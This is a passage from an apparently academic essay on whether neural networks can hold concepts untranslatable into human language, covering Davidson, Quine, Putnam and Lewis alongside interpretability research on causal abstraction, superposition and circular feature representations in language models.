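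If Kuhn is right, people can find out that something is a language by learning to speak it, so the relativist has a test that doesn't depend on translation. A defender of Davidson could answer, as Mantykoski does about Martian, that English grows when people learn new terms such as "phlogiston," which is in English dictionaries. But anyone who gives this answer concedes that English could not express the concept of phlogiston before it acquired the word.

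Kuhn's example is much better evidence for unfamiliar concepts than for untranslatable ones. Historians learn to use "phlogiston" with the help of the many words they share with the old chemists, such as those for candles, metals and ash.

### Languages with a different structure

Most of these examples concern missing words. In his book *Alien Structure* (2024), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether a language could be built from different kinds of parts. Familiar languages have expressions that refer to things, such as "Socrates", and expressions that say something about them, such as "is wise". Eklund imagines an explorer who returns from a distant planet, where she learned the inhabitants' language by living among them. The inhabitants have successful science, but their words belong to none of our categories.

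Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, uses logic to give a modest example of a structural difference. Propositional logic treats each of the sentences "All dogs bark" and "Rex is a dog" as a single unit, so it can't show that together they imply "Rex barks". Predicate logic can, because it has expressions for individuals, properties and "all". Eklund calls predicate logic alien relative to propositional logic, and calls a language alien without qualification if it has kinds of parts that no familiar language has. To explain why he believes such languages are possible, he asks whether it wouldn't be a miracle if the familiar languages already covered every possibility (quoted in Mahant's 2025 review of *Alien Structure*).

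It is hard to give a convincing example of an alien language. Suppose every sentence of a language is a string of words of a single type, such as "αβγ". An English speaker can paraphrase this as "α, β and γ stand in relation R to each other", and the language then seems to differ from familiar ones only on the surface. An alien sentence seems familiar if Eklund explains it in English, and may seem meaningless if he doesn't. He accepts that this makes it hard to argue from examples, but denies that it shows there are no alien languages.

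In a later book, Davidson claimed that no one can understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, which is saying something of something. In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, Eklund points out that the evidence for such claims comes from sentences people use, and that a claim about all possible sentences is much stronger. He also denies that Davidson's 1974 argument fills this gap.

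Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies to Eklund that human languages can represent anything that any language can. If angels have a word "flurg", an English speaker can stipulate that a term F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund anticipated this move and answered that F would not represent the thing in the same way. Richardson responds by stipulating that F also preserves whatever matters in the logical form of "flurg". He accepts that people might not be able to do this in practice, but sees no reason to call it impossible.

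Richardson still thinks that a language can be alien, because direct understanding of it may take mental abilities that people lack. Someone can know that the borrowed word F means whatever the angels mean by it and still be unable to think what they think. Mantykoski's enlarged English has the same limitation, since people can easily borrow a word but may be unable to learn to understand it.

### Two objections from AI

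In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that AI systems could have contents that human language doesn't express. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and many other sources, and identifies a crucial factor. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as carriers. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or a cause that doesn't fit "disease", "violence" or any other human category.

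Their other example is an AI system that makes maps and is free to redesign its methods. It adopts stranger and stranger projections, mixes spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and uses symbols that each depend on all the others for their meaning. Eventually, nobody can read the maps or translate them into anything recognisable as a map. People understand even less here than in the lifespan example, where they at least know that the system is sorting things into a category.

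Cappelen and Dever raise two objections to the idea that radical translation will always succeed. First, an interpreter may follow the procedure and see that a system is classifying objects, but have no category of her own that divides them in the same way. Second, the procedure may not get started, because it needs beliefs and desires, or rational action, or knowledge, and they suspect that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only something loosely like beliefs. They consider the second objection more important.

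The lifespan example supports the first objection but does little to weaken Davidson's argument. People can already talk about the patients, the birds and the weather, so this is the kind of local mismatch that he accepted. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that people might also learn the category by studying enough examples. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, compares such cases to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are either green and observed before a certain date or blue and not observed before it. "Grue" works like any other predicate, although stranger words might be too hard to learn in practice.

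The maps are a better candidate for total failure, but their strangeness alone doesn't show that they have alien content. According to Mahant, Eklund argues that maps may express the same kind of content as English sentences in a different form. In that case, the AI system's maps would be an unfamiliar code. Conversely, Cappelen and Dever point out that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may not mean that Lucie is high risk, since familiar words don't guarantee familiar content.

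The second objection limits Davidson's argument, because his account of interpretation doesn't show that a network's contents must be translatable if the network has no beliefs and holds no sentences true. But Davidson would probably have denied that such a network had any concepts, since he thought that creatures without language, such as cats, have no thoughts. Cappelen and Dever would have to defend a broader idea of content, on which a system can represent things without having beliefs.

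An interpreter can start with the sentences a language model produces, but translating those sentences is different from translating the model's features. Davidson's method applies to speakers and the sentences they hold true, and a feature is neither. People can understand a friend without knowing what any pattern of activity in her brain represents. Similarly, a model could write fluent English and still have features that no one can translate.

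### Evidence from inside a network

Davidson's interpreter couldn't look inside the speaker, but a researcher who can record and change a model's activations may be able to show that a feature represents something before she can say what it represents. Harding gives three conditions for representation. The hardest to establish without a translation is that the feature can misrepresent, because this seems to require knowing what the feature is supposed to detect.

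Suppose a researcher finds a feature that corresponds to the unknown factor in the lifespan example. Removing the feature makes the system's predictions worse, so the system uses it. In one town, the feature is active and the system predicts shorter lives, but people there live longer. The system may have detected the factor when it was absent, or the factor may have been present but outweighed by the effect of a new hospital.

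To find out, the researcher could give the system fuller records from before the hospital opened. If the feature switched off, and also did so in other towns where predictions had failed but not where they had succeeded, the original activations were probably mistakes. This test resembles shining a lamp on the dog at dusk to see whether the speaker takes back "bok". The researcher would then have evidence of misrepresentation without being able to say what the factor was.

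She would still depend on translation elsewhere, because she has to know that the records describe towns and that the output predicts lifespans. Davidson could therefore treat the factor as another local failure surrounded by successful translation. But the test would show that a particular feature can qualify as a representation before anyone has translated it.

The map-making system gives her less to work with. Suppose delivery vehicles steer by its maps and reliably arrive. That would be good evidence that the maps carry information about the roads. She could then change one symbol at a time and see which vehicles went wrong. If changing a symbol sent them all to a bridge that had closed, she would have learned something about what the symbol stood for. The evidence that the maps represent anything would also be the beginning of a translation, which supports Davidson, though she might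 not be able to complete it.

Translators have many more places to start with a language model, because it learns from human writing and produces text that people can read. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* draws on Davidson to dispute the philosopher Beatrice Fazi's proposal that such models construct self-enclosed worlds. Total failure of translation is therefore unlikely for these models. Davidson's argument doesn't rule out the more realistic possibility that particular features, such as the puzzling pair in Gemma, have no match in any human language.

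## Why some interpretation can always be found

An interpreter who can't find a match for a feature has no adequate translation of it. She may also find that too many interpretations fit everything she observes. If every system has some interpretation that fits it, finding one for a neural network shows very little about the network.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine's linguist translates "Gavagai" as "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages, which are short stretches of a rabbit's life. People would agree to "Gavagai?" in the same situations whichever of these it meant. She could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out rabbit parts, since the ear and the foot are different parts. But the expression she translates as "is the same as" might mean "belongs with", and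 then "yes" would also be correct if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part.

Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. His indeterminacy of translation concerns whole sentences. He thought two complete translation manuals could both fit everything people are disposed to say, yet translate some sentences in ways nobody would consider equivalent. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right, not just that the linguist can't find out. This conclusion depends on his premise that behaviour and stimulation are the only evidence about meaning. Researchers who study networks can also look at activations, so for them it is an open question whether the extra evidence rules out the rival interpretations.

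### Putnam's permutation

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam found a method for producing rival interpretations. Suppose the world contains only a cat named Felix, a dog named Rex and a parrot named Polly. Rex barks, Felix and Rex have fur, and Rex chases Felix. To get a new interpretation, replace Felix with Rex, Rex with Polly and Polly with Felix in everything the words refer to.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
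|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Felix |
| "barks" | Rex | Polly |
| "has fur" | Felix, Rex | Rex, Polly |
| "chases" | Rex chasing Felix | Polly paired with Rex |

Every word now refers to something else, but "Rex barks" is still true, because "Rex" refers to Polly and "barks" applies to Polly. "Felix barks" is still false. The same goes for every other sentence made from these words and logical words such as "not" and "everything". If a name n refers to r(n), a predicate P applies to the things in the set E(P), and π is the permutation, then

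r(n) is in E(P) if and only if π(r(n)) is in π(E(P))

This holds because π never sends two objects to the same object.

The two interpretations still agree on whether "Rex barks" is true after Rex stops barking. The permuted interpretation makes the same replacements in the new facts, so "barks" then applies to nothing and the sentence is false on both. Davidson's interpreter relies on which sentences people hold true in which circumstances, and this evidence can't distinguish the two interpretations. Davidson accepted this because he thought an interpretation only had to get the truth conditions of whole sentences right, and these are the same on both.

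With a freer choice of referents, an interpreter can also turn mistakes into truths. If someone believes that Felix barks and Rex doesn't, she is wrong, unless "Felix" refers to Rex and "Rex" to Felix. Lewis (1984) writes in *Putnam's Paradox* that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory this way, if the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. He compares this to a man who dismisses a counterexample to his theory as a misreading of his words, because he "intended that there be no counterexamples."

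The obvious remedy is to add a rule, such as that "Rex" must refer to whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that this rule is just more theory to interpret. An interpreter can find a referent for "causes" that makes the rule true along with everything else. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to obey the rule, which is different from making the sentence that states it true. If Polly played no part in people's use of "Rex", then "Rex" doesn't refer to Polly, whatever anyone takes "causes" to mean. Lewis's answer seems right, but it leaves open which rule is correct.

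### Rocks that run programs

Putnam similarly argued in 1988 that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain simple type. The philosopher John Searle suggested in 1990 that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, asking which algorithm a network runs would be pointless.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's argument. The exact physical state of a rock never repeats, because outside influences keep changing it. Its states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 can be labelled s₁ to s₇, one for each minute. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B. If A is defined as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires.

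The standard reply is that a mapping must also hold for states the system could have been in. If something had warmed the rock slightly at 12:03, its next state might not have matched the program's next state. The program may also have a rule that C leads to D, even if this run never reaches C. For the rock to run the program, it would need a possible state that corresponds to C and would lead to one that corresponds to D. Putnam's mapping copies only a single run of the program, much as a videotape of someone's life shows what she did but can't respond as she would have if things had gone differently.

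Chalmers found that this reply is not enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a run of the program from a different starting state. The clock and dial then satisfy every "what if" requirement for any program without inputs.

It is harder to interpret a system as running a program that takes inputs. But the interpretation still works if the system has a dial, gives the right outputs, and keeps a complete record of its inputs, because an interpreter can work out from the record which state the program would be in. For example, a system like this that always outputs zero would count as running a program that checks whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way.

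Chalmers therefore required a system to have separate parts that affect one another as the variables of the program do. A fake could pass this test only if every part kept a record of all the others. With three parts, the fake would grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size within 100 steps, which is too large to exist in practice. Chalmers also required each variable to have its own physical region. He conceded that this may be too strict, since ordinary computers move variables around in memory. Neural networks often don't meet this requirement either, because they spread one variable across many neurons that also carry other information.

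### Natural properties and real patterns

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proposed a limit on interpretation based on what words refer to. Any collection of objects, however miscellaneous, corresponds to some property, but Lewis thought only a few properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities. Natural properties make better referents, so an interpretation on which a word means "blue" beats an otherwise equally good one on which it means "grue". He applied the same idea to objects, so his cat Bruce is a better referent than the cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce.

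Naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis allowed other considerations to outweigh it, since "grue" does mean grue. His proposal works well against Putnam's permutations, which have to vary what "barks" applies to in contrived ways as circumstances change. It helps Quine's linguist much less because, as Lewis acknowledged, rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all.

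Lewis denied that "natural" just means natural for us. He held that the most natural properties are those that physicists discover, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these. By that standard, human concepts have no special status. Defining "casino" in terms of mass and charge would take a very long chain, and defining whatever the puzzling pair of features in Gemma tracks may not take a longer one.

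But nobody can write out these definitions, so an interpreter is likely to judge naturalness by what is easy to say in her own language. "Grue" sounds contrived because its definition in terms of green and blue mentions a date. Goodman pointed out that people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Chalmers doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural physical states that could settle the argument about rocks. Naturalness therefore helps most in ruling out interpretations that are contrived by almost any standard, and least in choosing between a human concept and one that people merely find strange.

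In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that depends less on human taste. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data uses the pattern and is shorter than a list of the data. An image of black and white bars with a few stray dots contains a real pattern, because "alternating bars ten dots wide, except for these dots" is shorter than a list of every dot. Dennett didn't require anyone to have found the shorter description, so a pattern could be real even if people had no concept for it.

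This test excludes Putnam's rock if the description has to include the mapping. The mapping lists the rock's states one by one, so calling the rock a computer doesn't make the description any shorter. But the test has weaknesses. The length of a description depends on the language it's written in, although this matters less as the data grows. Dennett also accepted that two people could find different real patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be nothing to decide between them. And wallpaper has a real pattern without being about anything, so passing the test doesn't show that a pattern has content.

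### Matching networks to algorithms

Researchers can check the "what if" requirement directly, because they can put a network into states it would not otherwise have reached. In causal abstraction, for example, they propose an algorithm and test whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

Suppose a network is given two pairs of shapes and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm for this checks each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers look for the part of its activations that records whether the first pair matches. They give the network a pair of triangles followed by a circle and a square, for which the answer is "no". Then they replace that part of the activations with the corresponding part from an input whose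 first pair doesn't match. The same swap in the algorithm changes its answer to "yes", because neither pair now matches, so the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

The relevant part of the activations is rarely a neat group of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites an activation h as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and use φ⁻¹ to turn the list back into an activation:

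h → φ(h) → swap → φ⁻¹ → new activation

A flexible map can make a network appear to compute something it never computes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that takes two pairs of shapes. The circuit checks whether the first pair matches and separately works out the final answer from all four shapes in one step. It never checks the second pair by itself. But whether the second pair matches follows from the other two results, so a reversible map can produce that check as if it were a variable in the circuit.

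Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If researchers may use any reversible map, then every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect match for every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
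- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption plays much the same role as the complete record of inputs in Chalmers's example. If every input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from its activation, compute the value of any variable in any algorithm, and present that value as part of the activation. After a swap, the reverse map can select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map performs the computation that the interpreter then attributes to the network.

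The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on a small network that had learned a version of the pairs task.

| Map | What it assumes | Match with the two-check algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no rewriting) | Each variable has its own neurons | Generally the worst |
| Linear (in effect, a rotation) | Each variable has its own directions | Falls sharply in the third layer |
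| Non-linear (a second network) | A variable may take any form the map can unpick | Nearly perfect in every layer |

A researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer keeps the two checks separate by the third layer. The non-linear maps remove that evidence. They also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, though the task had only two possible answers.

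The results are more striking for language models, which had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues found non-linear maps that matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model is a null model, a comparison case built without the structure being sought. Since these models had learned nothing, the perfect score came from the maps' ability to find a match.

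Training still affected how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers matched the model almost perfectly throughout training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. Dennett's test would pick up this kind of difference, because the trained model needs a shorter map.

Restricting researchers to linear maps would avoid the theorem, but only by assuming that networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a pattern's direction to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store the symbol's position. A linear map would miss this unfamiliar code. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, which makes the restriction reasonable for now.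 But researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find an exception. Sutter and colleagues leaned toward linear maps for the task with the names because the maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, but could not give a principled reason for this preference.

### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations are common even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could, for example, check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check for each input whether it alone is true. The network was small enough for the researchers to search almost exhaustively for explanations.

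The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations such as "and" and "or". An average of 536 readings fitted each circuit, or 45,543 in total. In a separate search, they started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

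The 159 matches are more worrying than the circuit readings, because the readings had to fit only the network's ordinary activations, while the matches also passed intervention tests. Some of the rival explanations may be compatible, though, because a network could contain two working copies of the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations.

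As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one match with an algorithm, and none had only one explanation based on a circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons for each.

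Language models perform far more tasks than these networks but are also vastly larger, so it is hard to predict how many rival explanations they would have. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

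### Choosing among interpretations that fit

Geiger and colleagues treat Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of the arguments about rocks and walls. They still accept that a network implements every algorithm that some reversible map can match to it, because researchers can use the map to control the network. But many of these algorithms explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases that researchers haven't examined.

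Suppose a child can do the pairs task with shapes and faces. If she checks each pair and compares the results, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. An algorithm that an interpreter read into her behaviour afterwards gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on the names task. Accuracy was low when none of the test names had been used to train the map. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of finding the variable.

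A map's success on new cases is therefore much better evidence than a perfect score on familiar ones. But researchers have to decide which new cases belong to the same task. They would naturally assume that the task stays the same when a name changes, or when a question about prices uses Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. If a model distinguished between cases that look alike to people, a correct interpretation could fail the researchers' test.

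Researchers also need to prefer some interpretations over others to say that a network has made a mistake. As with "bok", an algorithm that builds in every exception fits the network better than a simpler one that treats those exceptions as mistakes. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still better predict what the network will do with new inputs.

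## Whether superposition shows unfamiliar concepts

Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a model because they often respond to several unrelated things. The model could be sorting the world into categories no person would use, or it could have ordinary concepts and spread each of them over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list of numbers h, and then recover the original list:

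h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₙfₙ

recovered xᵢ = max(0, fᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the direction for feature i. To read that feature, the network computes the dot product fᵢ·h, adds a fixed number bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero. If bᵢ is negative, the result is zero unless fᵢ·h exceeds −bᵢ.

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so if a network stores five features in two dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap. One active feature then makes others look partly active, which is called interference. When the features were usually active, Elhage and colleagues' network avoided interference by storing only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

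Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart. If every direction has length one, the dot product is cos 72° ≈ 0.309 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.809 for the others. The table gives the dot product for each feature when one or two features are active at full strength.

| Feature | Only 1 active | 1 and 2 active | 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
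| 1 | 1 | 1.309 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 1.309 | 0.618 |
| 3 | −0.809 | −0.5 | 0.191 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose the network counts a feature as present if its product is above 0.309. It correctly identifies feature 1 when only that feature is active, and features 1 and 2 when they are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active, it misses both and reports feature 2, which is absent. No other threshold would fix this, because it would have to be below 0.191 to detect features 1 and 3 and at least 0.618 to exclude feature 2. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves a condition that determines, for any set of directions, how many features can be active at once with thresholds still working for every combination. For the pentagon, only one feature can be active at a time.

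The pentagon is still worthwhile if features seldom occur together. If five independent features are each active half the time, two or more are active together 81% of the time. That falls to 8% if each is active a tenth of the time, and to 0.1% if each is active a hundredth of the time. A network can then represent five features instead of two and rarely make a mistake.

The trade-off is much better in larger networks, because directions can overlap less when there are more dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of magnitude 1/7 between any two directions. Thresholds then work for every combination of up to three active features and for some larger combinations, including an example with six. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features a network can store and read with weighted sums can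 grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

### Familiar content in a crowded code

Suppose the five features in the pentagon are Paris, chess, rain, the past tense and recipes, in that order, and that one of the two neurons points the same way as Paris. This neuron responds strongly to Paris and weakly to chess and recipes, while rain and the past tense push it down. A researcher labeling it would need a category that covers Paris, chess and recipes but leaves out rain. There is no such category, yet the network has only five concepts, all ordinary.

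Superposition therefore explains why single neurons look meaningless, but it gives no reason to think that the model's concepts are strange, because it concerns how the model encodes them. Pierucci and colleagues, who think that models may well have concepts that people lack, also distinguish superposition, as a way of encoding something, from the question of whether people can understand what is encoded.

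A network can make strange mistakes without having strange concepts. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a network stores the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour as three evenly spaced directions in a plane. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red and a salmon pink that differ only by equal amounts of each get the same pair of numbers. A network that used this code would confuse colours that most people can easily tell apart, even though its only concepts are red, green and blue.

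The pentagon produces a similar error when a text about rain in Paris registers as a text about chess. An interpreter who only maximised agreement would say that the chess direction means "chess, or Paris and rain together", just as she would translate "bok" as "cat, or small dog at dusk". The simpler reading, "chess", is better supported because the overlaps between directions predict exactly when the false reports of chess will occur. The principle of humanity would not have led her to this explanation, since no person mistakes rain in Paris for chess. She has to know which errors superposition produces to tell a network's errors from its meanings.

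But superposition doesn't guarantee that the content is familiar, either. A pentagon could also store five distinctions that nobody has a word for. Elhage and colleagues wanted their notion of a feature to allow for this. Their example was a chemical structure that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might use before chemists understood it. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) make the same point about vision models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Features can be numerous, nearly perpendicular and rarely active, as the theory requires, without matching human concepts.

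### When overlap would matter more

Superposition would be more than a storage method if models used the interference. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found a mild form of this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a network like Elhage's to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. Unlike the artificial features in the earlier experiments, related words tend to occur together. The network gave related words overlapping directions so that they reinforced each other.

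"Beatles", for example, was too rare to get a nearly separate direction. The network could hardly recover the word on its own, but in 81% of the test passages that contained it, the other words improved the recovery. A threshold helped prevent false reports of "Beatles" when the related words appeared without it. Similarly, "December" helped the network recover "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out.

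This result weakens an assumption that Elhage and colleagues considered especially important, that researchers can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. The direction for "Beatles" does not work on its own. The network's way of storing associations is unfamiliar, but the associations themselves are familiar, since people also expect Christmas in December.

Interference would support an unfamiliar concept only if a model used a combination of overlaps in a way that people couldn't describe by naming the features involved. Suppose a later layer in the pentagon network used the false chess signal to improve the network's predictions about texts on rain in Paris. The chess direction would then have a second use, but "Paris and rain together" would describe that use well. If hundreds of features contributed to such a signal, this kind of description might be too long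 for anyone to understand.

Superposition would also raise a harder problem if how we separated features depended on the method we chose. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" seem to be real features in a way that "cat + car" and "cat − car" are not, although either pair can describe the same activations. Sparsity is a reason to prefer the ordinary pair, because we can describe a text about cats with "cat" alone, while the other pair requires half of "cat + car" plus half of "cat − car".

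Sparsity doesn't always show whether two features represent one quantity or two. Sparse autoencoders normally use only positive strengths, so they need two features for a single quantity that can go up or down, as a person might use "hot" and "cold" for temperature. Two features that point in opposite directions could therefore be one quantity, or they could be unrelated features that share a line because they seldom occur together, like the opposite pairs in Elhage's networks. The puzzling pair in Gemma might be either, and its geometry alone isn't enough to tell which. Superposition doesn't explain the pair very well, though, because features that fire this often would often interfere with each other if they shared a line.

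Curved features leave even more room for choice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can capture a curve with a small group of features that together cover all of it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Someone who labelled the features one by one would infer different concepts from the two lists. The choice is harmless if researchers can convert one list into the other. But it means that a feature nobody can label may be an arbitrary slice of something familiar, so researchers should check whether it is part of a larger shape before they call it an unfamiliar concept.

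### Strange codes that people worked out

Othello-GPT, the network that learned the board game from lists of moves, stores the board in a simple way, but it seemed complicated at first because researchers were looking for the wrong familiar concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple probes could tell black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% at telling whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or the opponent. The network has to predict both players' moves, so it makes sense for it to track discs this way, even though a disc's label then switches every turn while its colour stays the same.

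Small networks trained on modular addition use a stranger code. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 if there are twelve hours. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that a network had learned to do this with trigonometry. It represents a number as an angle, stored as a cosine and a sine, and can then add two angles x and y with identities such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

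On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding these angles gives 420°, which automatically wraps around to 60°, the angle for 2.

Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network and tested whether it depended on these angles. When they kept only the part of each number's representation that held the sines and cosines, the network still got 94% of its answers right. When they removed only that part, it got 3% right. The network's code is unfamiliar, since hardly anyone would add 8 and 6 by multiplying cosines, but the numbers and their sum are familiar.

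Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles in full-sized language models as well. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, place the days of the week in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day d is near the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The first coordinate alone doesn't identify the day. It groups Tuesday with Sunday and Wednesday with Saturday, which would look like a bizarre way to classify days to a researcher who hadn't seen the whole circle.

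Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. They gave the models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. They then moved the starting day's activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as swapping in the new day's whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circle but solved only 8 problems, so a model can have a suitable representation without being able to use it well.

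*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic in ordinary base 10, rather than by turning around the circle as the small networks do with numbers. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds six to eight, gets 14 and converts that to February. The addition uses repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but not 12. This is compatible with the interventions on the circle, because changing the starting day or month changes what goes into the sum, whatever method the model uses to add.

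Circles can also come from the training text. In the Wikipedia passages that Prieto and colleagues used, January appears more often with December and February than with August. This pattern was enough to put the months in a circle, even though their network never had to calculate with months.

The shape of a representation can also mislead researchers about what it represents. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation of Monday slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represented time continuously, with a meaning for every point between two days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

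They found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, where neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it by similar amounts. They then gave the model texts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

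Uncertainty about the day did not produce activations on the circle between two days either. When a text presented both Monday and Tuesday as possible, the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle. Steering the model around the circle from an early layer also changed its behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Weekday names account for part of this stepping, and Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't fully understand what such steps mean. But together the results are good evidence against reading a point between two days as a time of day. Anyone who read it that way would be relying on the drawing of a circle, since the model does not use those points that way. The results may differ for colours and other concepts that vary continuously.

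### How far the linear picture holds

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version is false if the day of the week counts as a feature, because models represent it as a position on a circle, which takes two directions. Researchers have also found that several language models arrange numbers in spirals. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

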